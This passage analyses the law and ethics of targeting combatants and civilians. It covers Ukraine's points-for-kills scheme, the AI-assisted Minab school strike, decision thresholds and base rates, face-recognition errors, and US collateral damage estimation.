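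Kasher, who ranks a state's own soldiers above foreign civilians, agrees that an army should spare enemy soldiers who pose no real threat. But Kasher and the philosopher Larry May would judge civilians individually too, which could expose the owner of a munitions factory to attack. Blum leaves civilian immunity as it is, so judging soldiers individually can only reduce the number of people an army may target.

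The threat test is hard to reconcile with existing law. Article 43 makes nearly all members of the armed forces combatants, and the states that negotiated it in 1977 expressly rejected an older distinction between members who fight and those who don't. Blum accepts that the article would need a new interpretation. She also concedes that the test would cost money, that some armies would ignore it, and that others might avoid buying better sensors because these would bring stricter duties. If the test significantly raised the risks or costs of fighting a war effectively, she would drop or revise it.

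The time element is the weakest part of Blum's argument. An infantryman who is harmless while bathing may fight for months afterward, and a sleeping bomber pilot may kill hundreds of people the next day. Blum answers that retreating troops may never return to the fight. Whether that justifies sparing them depends on how likely they are to return and how much harm they would do, which an attacker would have to estimate for each group. The case for sparing cooks and bandsmen is stronger, because their work stays much the same throughout the war.

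### Capture where killing is unnecessary

In 2009 the ICRC proposed a narrower limit as an interpretation of existing law. Its *Direct Participation in Hostilities* is mainly a guide to when civilians lose their protection, but Part IX limits the force an attacker may use against anyone who is a lawful target to what is necessary for a legitimate military purpose. It cites the ICRC jurist Jean Pictet, who wrote that an army should not wound a soldier it can capture, or kill one it can stop by wounding.

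Part IX of the ICRC's guidance gives the example of an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who is passing targeting information by phone to an attacking air force. The civilian is probably a lawful target. But if the side under attack firmly controls the area, its troops may be able to arrest the civilian without extra danger to themselves or bystanders, in which case they should not kill. The ICRC does not ask troops to accept any additional risk, and it expects Part IX to add little to the existing limits on force in large battles between well-equipped forces.

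The experts whom the ICRC consulted disagreed sharply. Some thought lethal force was permissible only when capture was impossible, while others insisted that the law contains no duty to capture. But by the ICRC's account, nobody argued that soldiers must take greater risks to save an enemy or that they may kill where there is manifestly no military need. Critics still rejected the published guidance, including the retired US colonel Hays Parks, who subtitled his reply "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect".

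Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, defended the same conclusion on firmer legal ground. Goodman argues that the law forbids killing when capture would achieve the same result without endangering the attackers, based on the Article 35 ban on unnecessary suffering and on Article 41, which protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". In one of his cases, special forces find an enemy commander in the shower, unaware of them and easy to seize, and shoot him in the back of the head. In another, planners conclude weeks in advance that capturing a man would be militarily easier than killing him, but decide to kill him because holding him prisoner would harm diplomatic relations.

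This in effect ranks enemy lives last in a strict order of priorities, below the mission and the safety of the troops. Goodman also discusses a stronger version, under which convenience alone would not justify a killing. For example, a platoon could not drop grenades on a man trapped in a well just to save its energy for the next day.

In *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, three former US Army lawyers and the law professor Laurie Blank set out the main military reply (Corn, Blank and colleagues, 2013). They argue that an enemy remains a target until he surrenders or is physically unable to fight, and that he must make his surrender clear. They write that even Additional Protocol I, the most humanitarian treaty on warfare, contains no general duty to use the least harmful means. They add that US soldiers train to fire three-round bursts at the centre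 of the body as soon as they identify an enemy, because hesitation puts their own side at risk. A clear rule is easier to teach and apply, and in their view it also protects soldiers from moral harm.

The argument from the treaty's silence works against a general duty to capture, but less well against Goodman, because he relies on two articles in the treaty. The shower case depends on whether the commander is already "in the power" of the troops standing behind him, and that wording allows either answer. The argument about hesitation is convincing for a soldier who meets an enemy in a trench, but it has little bearing on planners who have weeks to decide. Corn and colleagues object that decisions made from a distance are also intensely demanding. That may be true, but a decision can be demanding even when there is plenty of time to make it.

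Armed drones put no crew in danger, so the attacker's safety is rarely a reason to kill rather than capture. But an aircraft cannot take a prisoner, which limits the effect of the duty to capture. Goodman's rule would permit the strike unless troops or ground robots were close enough to make the capture.

### Counting combatants in the proportionality test

Rosenzweig goes further and argues that a combatant's life counts in its own right. He separates a soldier's military value, which changes with circumstances, from the value of the soldier's life, which stays constant. He treats the destruction of military value as a military advantage and the loss of life as "combatant collateral damage", and an attack would be unlawful if that damage were excessive compared with the advantage. He presents this as a proposal for how the law should develop, not as a description of current law.

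Rosenzweig's illustration gives every life 10 points and a typical soldier's military value 90, so killing is normally justified. The military value could fall to 60, 30 or even 5 for a soldier whose work has little effect on the battlefield. If "excessive" meant only "greater", an army could kill any soldier whose military value was at least 10. For the naked soldier, the value might be low enough to require a less lethal method. Rosenzweig stresses that the points only illustrate the reasoning and that he does not want commanders to put numbers on lives.

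Applied to the Highway of Death, the scale counts 400 deaths as 4,000 points of harm, or 10 per death. The number of dead may not affect the result of the test. If each soldier's military value is *m*, the advantage of killing all of them is 400*m*, and the result again depends on whether *m* is large enough compared with 10. A larger column would increase the harm and the advantage in the same proportion. The number of dead matters only when the advantage does not grow with it, as when the attack serves to block a road or destroy equipment.

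The proposal's result is clearest when an attacker can choose between a person and an object. If killing a fighter pilot and destroying a fighter aircraft would bring equal military benefit, existing law allows either, but Rosenzweig would require the attacker to choose the aircraft. A targeting program could apply this rule as a tie-break without assigning a value to a life.

Harder cases need such a figure. In Rosenzweig's third scenario, the first target contains ten combatants and 20 civilians, and the second contains 100 combatants and ten civilians. Their military value is again equal, so existing law favours the second target, where fewer civilians will die. If a combatant's life counts as a fraction *k* of a civilian's, the total harm is 20 + 10*k* at the first target and 10 + 100*k* at the second, so the first is the better choice if *k* is more than one-ninth. Even a modest weight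 on combatants would therefore lead the attacker to kill ten more civilians to spare 90 combatants.

Rosenzweig recognises the danger and says that no clear guidance is possible for this case. But he suggests an answer later in his article, where he tells commanders to do everything feasible to reduce civilian harm before they consider enemy lives. This gives civilians strict priority over combatants, so a commander who followed it would choose the second target. The rule would protect enemy soldiers in fewer cases, but it removes the main humanitarian objection to counting them.

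The practical objections remain. A commander would need to know what each enemy soldier does and how much it affects the fighting, and Rosenzweig accepts that this may be too complicated in the middle of a battle. Corn and colleagues' argument for clear rules is a stronger objection here than it is to Goodman's rule, which doesn't require estimating an individual's military value.

The same reasoning would protect soldiers from their own commanders. Rosenzweig would forbid an operation whose expected losses are too high for what it can achieve, and cites the Japanese assault on Port Arthur in 1904, in which General Nogi lost 18,000 poorly equipped soldiers in a day.

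### Ukraine's points for killing soldiers

Ukraine assigns a positive value to enemy deaths. Under a scheme launched in 2024, military units earn points for strikes on Russian soldiers and equipment, and spend them on drones and other gear in an online shop called Brave1 Market. According to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*, the points come from hits confirmed in DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield information system. Units must supply video as proof.

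The point values have changed as the war has. An early scale reported by United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, gave 6 points for killing a soldier, 40 for destroying a tank and up to 50 for a mobile rocket system. A unit could exchange 43 points for a Vampire bomber drone, which it could earn by killing eight soldiers. By August 2025 a tank was worth only 8 points and a drone pilot 25, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). That autumn officials doubled the reward for killing an infantryman to 12. NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* also lists 12 points for killing a soldier in 2026, and 8 for wounding one.

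On the early scale, a tank was worth almost seven soldiers. If the August value for tanks still applied after the autumn change, one soldier was worth one and a half tanks. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that battlefield conditions had forced the change, because Russia had pulled its equipment back from the front and was sending small groups of infantry forward. The values therefore reflect what the army most wants to destroy at the time, not a judgement about the worth of a Russian life.

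The scheme has grown quickly. The Kyiv Independent (2026) reported in April that about 95% of drone units had joined and that snipers and army aviation could now earn points. By mid-2026, more than 400 units had ordered equipment worth over 33 billion hryvnias (roughly $750 million) in less than a year, according to *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

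Its effect on the fighting is much less certain. The Independent reported that units in the scheme killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in the previous October. But the higher reward began only that autumn, so it can have influenced at most the last few weeks of the period. Ukraine may also have had more drones and more enrolled units by then, and Russia's new infantry tactics put more soldiers within reach. The comparison cannot separate these causes. The scheme more clearly moves equipment towards units with many confirmed hits, which one participant called "a self-reinforcing cycle".

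The scoring formula gives a unit 12 points for killing an enemy infantryman, whether he is attacking, retreating or bathing. A drone pilot is worth about twice as much. This is some evidence that an army can grade enemy soldiers by their military usefulness, as Blum and Rosenzweig would require. But the graders work from video after the strike, which is far easier than deciding beforehand whether to spare someone.

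Awarding 8 points for wounding an enemy soldier and 12 for killing one creates a legal risk. Under the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, an early treaty on weapons, disabling enemy soldiers is enough to achieve the purpose of war. A lightly wounded soldier may return to duty, which could justify some difference in reward. But if a unit can collect the extra 4 points by striking a wounded soldier again, the scale rewards unlawful killing when his wounds have already left him unable to fight. The point values alone do not show whether units can collect points this way.

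A scale can also reward capture, but the reward has to be large enough to offset the lower chance of success. Suppose a crew has a 50% chance of killing a soldier and a 10% chance of getting the same soldier to surrender. If a kill is worth 12 points, trying to kill the soldier earns 6 points on average, so trying for a capture earns more only if a capture is worth more than 60 points.

Units now also earn points for actions other than destruction, such as rescues and reconnaissance, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*. The values above include no deduction for killing a civilian or losing a soldier on the unit's own side, so restraint has to come from the law, orders and commanders. A kill on a quiet part of the front also earns as much as one that stops an assault. Designers of combat simulations face the same problem when they reward a learning system for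 each enemy unit destroyed.

### Banning autonomous weapons that target people

States could restrict the weapons that kill combatants instead of weighing combatants' deaths. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, meaning weapons that select and strike a person without a further human order. Such a ban would protect soldiers as well as civilians, and it would work even where nobody can be sure who is a combatant. Under the ban, a human sniper could still shoot the bathing soldier, and a drone pilot could still earn points for killing him. A crew could also still die inside a tank that an autonomous weapon had lawfully attacked as a vehicle.

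Arkin argues that robots can risk holding fire, which counts against a complete ban because a machine could wait to see whether a soldier surrenders. But the machine would have to recognise surrender, and using a points scale like Ukraine's as its objective would give it an incentive to fire.

States could have started negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026, at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots' own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference decides by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that states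 agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. An expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The conference produced no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and any single state can still block one in this forum.

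## Who bears the errors when a system identifies a threat

The law protects civilians from attack, but that protection does not help a civilian whom the attacker mistakes for an enemy combatant. Threat-detection software can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is when it classifies a harmless person or object as a threat, which in war mostly endangers civilians. A miss is when it fails to detect a real threat, which mostly endangers the attacker's own forces or the people they are defending. Unless the software improves, reducing one kind of error produces more of the other.

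### What a threshold implies

Suppose a program estimates the probability p that a person is a threat, and a commander can either attack or hold fire. Attacking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and holding fire is a mistake with probability p. If C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, attacking has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_M, that is, when p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

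The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. A commander who attacks only when the probability of a threat is above 0.9 acts as though a false alarm were nine times as bad as a miss, and a threshold of 0.1 implies the reverse. Small changes near the top of the scale matter a great deal, since raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the implied ratio from 9 to 99.

That ratio compares the harm of two errors, which may kill different numbers of people. Suppose a mistaken attack would kill one civilian, and letting a real attacker go would lead to an average of 0.5 soldiers' deaths. A commander who weights soldiers and civilians equally should attack when the probability that the target is an attacker exceeds 0.67. One who weights a soldier's life 3.33 times as heavily as a civilian's, the break-even ratio for plans A and B, should attack above 0.375. A threshold of 0.9 treats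 a mistaken attack as nine times as bad as a miss, but here it would imply that a civilian's life counts only 4.5 times as much as a soldier's, because a miss kills half a soldier on average. These figures give the attacker's own death no weight. If killing the attacker counted as a gain, as it does under Ukraine's points scheme, a miss would count as a greater loss and the threshold would fall.

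The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that nine in ten people scored at 0.9 really are threats. If only six in ten are, a commander who attacks at 0.9 intends to weigh a false alarm nine times as heavily as a miss but in practice weighs it only 1.5 times as heavily. Many programs produce a score that looks like a probability but isn't one. Even a calibrated program can become overconfident when an army uses it in a place where threats are rarer.

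The costs assigned to each error also have to be complete, as with any implied weight. A mistaken strike may turn a village against the army, and a bomber the system misses may kill civilians as well as soldiers.

Commanders can often look again before deciding whether to attack. Suppose a miss counts as 1 unit of harm and a false alarm as 9, and a second look would settle the question but add 0.3 units through delay and danger. Looking again is then the best choice when the probability that the target is a threat is between 0.3 and about 0.97. The option to look again raises the probability needed for an attack from 0.9 to about 0.97, although the weights on the two errors have not changed. If looking again endangers only a drone, it adds less harm, and the range in which the commander should do it widens.

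### Rare threats

A program with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the people it flags if real threats are rare. Take 10,000 people, of whom 100 are threats, and a program that detects 90% of threats and gives a false alarm for 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 real threats and 99 harmless people, so a flagged person is slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous. The same program gives very different results in other populations:

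| Real threats among 10,000 people | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

With 100 threats, the program classifies 98.9% of people correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would score slightly higher, at 99%, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to these systems. The program's list of 189 people contains 90 threats and 99 people who are not threats. An army that attacked everyone on it would be treating a false alarm as at most 0.91 times as bad as a miss. The calculation matters most when software searches a whole population for suspected militants, as Israel's Lavender system reportedly did in Gaza.

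A second check can remove most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would flag 81 of the 90 real threats and only about one of the 99 harmless people. But if the second analyst consults the database that misled the program, they may flag most of the 99 again.

An army that treats every man of military age in an area as a combatant accepts a very high error rate. Suppose 1,000 such men live in a district and 50 of them are fighters. The rule identifies all 50 but also misclassifies the other 950, so all of the false alarms fall on civilian men. A soldier who shoots one of the 1,000 on that basis alone has a 5% chance of shooting a fighter, and acts as though sparing a fighter were at least 19 times as bad as shooting a civilian.

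If analysts counted the men near a target as fighters when they labelled past cases, a program trained on those labels will learn to treat age and sex as evidence that someone is a fighter. A test on more cases that the same analysts labelled will then count the resulting false alarms as correct identifications.

### How much doubt the law allows

Additional Protocol I addresses false alarms by presuming that a person is a civilian when their status is in doubt. Article 52(3) makes a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. Taken literally, the two presumptions would forbid an attack if there were any doubt, which amounts to a threshold of 1.

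Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that states have always attacked some targets despite a degree of doubt, and ask how much doubt is too much. The negotiators of the Protocol left this open. They rejected a proposal by Belgium and the United Kingdom to end the presumption of civilian status once there were "reasonable grounds" for thinking that a person was about to commit a hostile act. Some delegates also wanted an exception for objects in areas where the opposing armies were in contact, because they thought the presumption would put soldiers at risk there.

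States broadly accept, at a minimum, that an attacker may not act on speculation. The 2016 edition of the US *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law presumes people or objects to be civilian in cases of doubt, but still ruled out attacks on "merely hypothetical or speculative" grounds. NATO's targeting doctrine of the same year recognised the presumption for objects but not for people. Britain's manual presumes a person to be civilian only in cases of "substantial doubt", and adds that this does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

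The British wording makes soldiers' safety a legal consideration before anyone considers proportionality or precautions. In the formula, more danger to the troops increases the harm from a miss and lowers the threshold. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, similarly makes the necessary certainty depend on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a mistake would do to protected people and objects as well as to the attacking forces.

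US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "positive identification" of a target, which their rules defined as "reasonable certainty" that it was legitimate. For counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, a 2013 White House policy required "near certainty" both about the target and that no non-combatant would be hurt. Schmitt and Schauss regard such standards as policy, not as evidence of a fixed legal threshold. They decline to set a number because they think the acceptable level of doubt depends on the circumstances.

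Two legal scholars they discuss, Geoffrey Corn and Adil Haque, go further. Corn borrows the standards of proof that US courts apply to police searches. He would require only reasonable suspicion for conventional military targets, probable cause for objects that civilians normally use, and a preponderance of evidence for civilians suspected of taking part in the fighting. Outside areas of active hostilities, attacks on unconventional targets would need something like clear and convincing proof. For every attack on a person, Haque would require at least a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, based on reliable evidence that clearly outweighs any contrary evidence. Above this minimum, the required certainty rises with the danger to civilians and falls with the military danger of sparing a real target. A reasonable belief might be enough to attack an insurgent leader when waiting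 is impossible, while attacking someone who does minor office work for an armed group might require near-certainty.

Haque's minimum rules out a result that the cost formula allows. Suppose a miss would kill ten soldiers and a false alarm would kill one civilian. If every life has equal weight, the threshold is 1/11, so a commander could attack people even if ten in every 11 of them were civilians. A presumption of civilian status that permits this means very little. Requiring a probability above one-half, whatever the harms on each side, would ensure that a false alarm never counted for less than a miss.

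Schmitt and Schauss express their approach in mathematical formulae but warn against applying them mechanically to targeting decisions. A human commander can weigh each case without naming a number. But a program that sorts people or objects into threats and non-threats needs a cut-off, so someone has to choose one, even if only by keeping the supplier's default.

A false alarm also distorts the proportionality test, which comes after a target is accepted. An attacker who has wrongly classed a civilian as a fighter no longer counts that person's death as harm, and may even count it as a gain.

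### What published accuracy figures leave out

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use machine learning to find objects in images. In February 2024, after US strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, describes this as the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes.

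Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures may not describe the version in use in 2026, and they don't show who would bear the errors. The 40 mistakes in every 100 could be tanks that the software overlooked, which endangers soldiers, or buses that it labelled as tanks, which endangers the passengers. An army would need separate rates for the two kinds of error to know whom its threshold puts at risk.

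### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168.

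The school stood next to a military target, a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts the distance at less than 100 yards. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a US military inquiry had preliminarily found that Centcom officers created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

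In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had carried out the strike on the school. It concluded that this strike and another the same day, which hit a sports complex and homes in the city of Lamerd, amounted to the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). Centcom denies responsibility for the Lamerd attack. Its commander told Congress in May that the school attack "correlated" with a US strike (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026). US officials did not answer when the mission asked them for information, and by late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

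The mission's main criticism of the school strike was that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had reached a similar view in March, citing the outdated intelligence. The duty to verify matters more here than the presumption of civilian status in Article 52(3). That presumption specifically covers schools, but it applies only in case of doubt, and an official who sees a building listed as an IRGC facility may have no doubt until someone checks the record.

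Several accounts suggest that people had raised doubts. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after US intelligence warned that it should come off. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had repeatedly ignored, for the sake of "expediency", warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the targeting platform displayed the alerts.

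Missing a note is negligent, but it doesn't show how the military weighed civilian lives. Ignoring an alert can, because officials who skip a check to save time are choosing between harms if they know the danger. Suppose they thought there was a 1% chance that an old entry concealed a building full of civilians, and that a strike on it would kill 157 people. Skipping the check would then risk an average of 1.57 deaths, so their decision would imply that they considered the delay worse than that. Delay can do military harm on the first day of a surprise attack, because ships leave port and commanders move. Nobody has published evidence of what odds the officials had in mind, or whether they thought about odds at all.

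### What AI contributed

During the war, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also suggested which unit should strike a target and with what weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Early reports cleared Maven of blame for the school strike in Minab, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who attributed the mistake to people.

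A later Bloomberg investigation attributed a larger role to the software. According to EconoTimes's summary, people involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC site, and that the school was among the targets Maven recommended on the first day. Some Centcom staff trusted these recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. It did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

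These accounts are compatible. People left the wrong label in the database, and Maven may have passed it on as if it were fresh analysis. It is unproven that Maven's recommendation made the strike more likely, because the school had been on a target list for years and officers might have chosen it without any software. The public evidence also does not show whether the staff would have caught the error if they had spent hours on the list, as in earlier wars, instead of minutes. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, by the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026), compares Minab with two earlier US mistakes, the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

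The pace of the campaign is a better reason to suspect that AI mattered. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. If 1% of the 13,000 targets were wrong, 130 strikes would be mistaken. At the same error rate, a force that could find and attack only 1,000 targets would make ten mistaken strikes. Faster software can therefore lead to more civilian deaths even if it is no less accurate than the people it replaces, unless the additional strikes shorten the war or take the place of deadlier ones.

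The former US official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that armies mainly use these systems for "generating as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible". An objective of that kind doesn't penalize false alarms. A school wrongly listed as a base adds one to the total, just as a real base does, until someone outside the program removes it. The people who check the list therefore have to weigh the harm of false alarms themselves, and at Minab they were working quickly and without civilian-harm specialists.

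Centcom has since tightened its procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and referring any discrepancy to a person. This should work better than rechecking the same database, because a public map is unlikely to contain the same mistakes. But maps omit some schools, and an enemy could list a barracks as a clinic. More importantly, CNN's sources describe a system that already produced warnings, so another alert will save civilians only if it stops the strike until someone has resolved it.

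### Watchlists and passport gates

Police and border agencies make a similar choice when they use face recognition, though a false match usually leads to a stop, search or arrest rather than a death. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more wanted people but also wrongly matches more people who aren't wanted.

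Suppose a camera scans 100,000 passers-by, 20 of whom are on a police watchlist. With a low match threshold, it finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly matches 100 other people. With a higher threshold, it finds 14 and wrongly matches 10. The low threshold finds four more wanted people but wrongly matches 90 more others, so it is better only if missing one wanted person is worse than 22.5 wrongful matches. That may be reasonable for a suspected murderer and absurd for a shoplifter, but a single threshold applies the same ratio to everyone on the list.

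An officer who compares the photographs before stopping anyone can catch some of these errors. But the officer's check is not independent of the software's, because the software selects the passers-by who most resemble the wanted people, and an officer is also most likely to confuse those faces.

The errors may also fall unevenly. Suppose 80,000 of the passers-by belong to one ethnic group and 20,000 to another, and at the low setting the software wrongly matches 40 people from the larger group and 60 from the smaller. The overall rate is one in 1,000, but the rate is one in 2,000 for the larger group and six in 2,000 for the smaller, so a member of the smaller group is six times as likely to be wrongly matched. A formula that only adds up errors does not reflect this difference, because it gives 100 false matches the same weight however they are distributed.

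Police could instead adopt a constraint, such as a maximum of one false match in 2,000 for every group. The system already meets this limit for the larger group. To meet it for the smaller group, police could raise the threshold for everyone and lose some leads, or buy software that distinguishes the smaller group's faces better. A separate threshold for each group would preserve more leads, but the system would have to classify each passer-by's ethnicity, and misclassifications would create new errors.

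An automated passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport and opens if they match. A false match admits an impostor, while a failure to match sends a genuine traveller to an officer. Raising the match threshold therefore sends more innocent people to an officer, whereas on a watchlist it flags fewer of them. If the software recognises one group's faces less reliably, people in that group will have to see an officer more often.

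## How expected civilian casualties are calculated before a strike

Once an army has accepted a target as genuine, its planners have to predict how many civilians the attack will harm. Scoring formulas, casualty limits and the proportionality test all depend on this prediction. The US armed forces call the procedure collateral damage estimation. The American Civil Liberties Union has published the 2009 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction for it, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, and the Pentagon later released a revised 2015 edition. Current practice may differ, because the Pentagon restricts access to the instruction and can revise it without announcing the changes.

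### Five questions and five levels

Before an attack, US forces have to answer five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected buildings, human shields or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties would the attack cause? Finally, would that harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher command have to decide whether to attack?

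The third question limits the search to methods that accomplish the mission. It doesn't settle whether to use a method that would spare five civilians but lower the chance of success from 90% to 80%. Under the scoring formula, that method is better if harm to five civilians outweighs a tenth of the mission's value.

To answer the second and third questions, analysts look up a weapon's collateral effects radius, the distance within which it poses an unacceptable risk to civilians. The radius is the reach of the blast or fragments plus an allowance for error. Technical staff calculate the allowance from two distances: the distance from the aim point within which 90% of the weapons land, and the distance from the target's recorded position within which its true position lies in 90% of cases. They square both distances, add the squares and take the square root of the sum. Distances of 6 and 8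 metres would give an allowance of 10 metres, so a weapon with a 90-metre reach would have a radius of 100 metres. Analysts draw this radius around the aim point or the outline of the target, and the ground it covers is the collateral hazard area.

The analysis has up to five levels. The early levels use a large radius and let the attacker choose almost any weapon, while the later ones shrink the radius by restricting the attack.

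| Level | Weapons the analyst considers | What leads to a "high" rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon | Civilians or civilian objects within one very large radius |
| 2 | Guided weapons only | The same, within a radius for guided weapons |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | The same, within that warhead's radius |
| 4 | Usually a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target | A civilian building close enough for the blast to damage it |
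| 5 | The weapon chosen at the earlier levels | More estimated casualties than the operation's limit |

At the first three levels, the radius is meant to keep a person's chance of a serious wound below 10%. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assume this person is standing without cover on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. At level 4, they instead assume that civilians are indoors, where a collapsing building is the main danger, and use a 1% threshold for structural damage from the blast.

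If the hazard area at one of the first four levels is clear, the target normally receives a "low" rating and the analysis stops. The analyst therefore looks for the loosest restrictions that satisfy a limit, and an attack that follows them may not be the one that harms the fewest civilians. A target that passes at level 1 can be attacked with almost any conventional weapon, even if a small guided bomb would reduce the remaining risk. The Joint Chiefs separately require everyone involved to take feasible steps to minimise civilian harm, but a low rating does not show whether they have done so.

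A low rating still leaves some risk. If ten people stood just outside the radius and each had a 9% chance of a serious wound, the attack would seriously wound 0.9 people on average, and the analyst would record none. The allowance for error should make the real risk at the edge lower than this in most attacks.

### From floor space to casualties

Level 5 produces an actual number. Analysts use it when the earlier levels have failed to clear the target, and for some sensitive targets whatever the earlier result. For each building or outdoor area that the weapon could affect, they calculate:

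Casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

Population density is the expected number of people per 1,000 square feet. The casualty factor is 1.0 for people outdoors and for buildings with any part in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half reaches.

For example, a two-storey house measuring 50 by 30 feet near a target has 3,000 square feet of floor space. If a quarter of the house is within the radius, 750 square feet count. If the density is 8 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 2 by night, and the casualty factor is 1.0, the daytime estimate is 0.75 × 8 = 6 casualties. The night estimate is 1.5, which the analyst rounds up to 2. If the operation's limit is 5, the analyst marks the target "Night attack only". Waiting may not matter if the target is a bunker, but a mobile missile launcher could be gone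 by dark.

A small shift in the aim point can change the estimate far more than it changes the real risk, which varies gradually with distance. If the same quarter of the house lay only in the outer half of the radius, the daytime estimate would fall from 6 to 1.5, or 2 after rounding, and the attack could go ahead by day. Moving the aim point until one corner of the house entered the inner half would bring the estimate back to 6.

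The formula also counts a wounded civilian the same as a dead one, because the fourth question in the 2009 edition is how many people the attack will injure or kill. On this measure, an attack that kills four people is better than one that kills one and wounds five. A commander who wanted to compare expected deaths, as in plans A and B, would also need to estimate how many of the casualties will die.

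Population density is the least certain number in the formula. Regional commands keep tables that list it by type of building, such as middle-class houses, slums, schools and warehouses, with separate figures for day, night and special events. War can quickly make these figures wrong. If the table gives one person per 1,000 square feet for a warehouse, the estimate for 750 affected square feet is 1, after rounding. If displaced families are sheltering there at 20 people per 1,000 square feet, the correct figure is 15. Analysts can replace the table's figure with observations of who uses a building, but the new estimate is valid only while those observations are current.

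The two editions give different results for large "dual-use" targets, such as a power station that supplies both the army and the public. Suppose 200 people work in one, and a quarter of the building is within the weapon's radius. Unless intelligence shows otherwise, analysts treat everyone inside as a civilian. Under the 2009 rules they counted all 200 as casualties, however little of the building the weapon could reach. Under the 2015 rules they count only those in the affected quarter, which gives 50. The newer figure is probably closer to the number of casualties a single bomb would cause. But if the casualty limit stays the same, commanders can approve attacks that they would have had to refer to a higher authority under the 2009 rules.

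### Human shields

Some civilians are near a target because the enemy has forced them to be there, and others have gone there voluntarily to protect it. Under both editions, analysts include the first group in the casualty estimate but leave out the second, on the ground that voluntary shields are taking a direct part in hostilities. If analysts don't know whether shields are there willingly, they treat them as protected.

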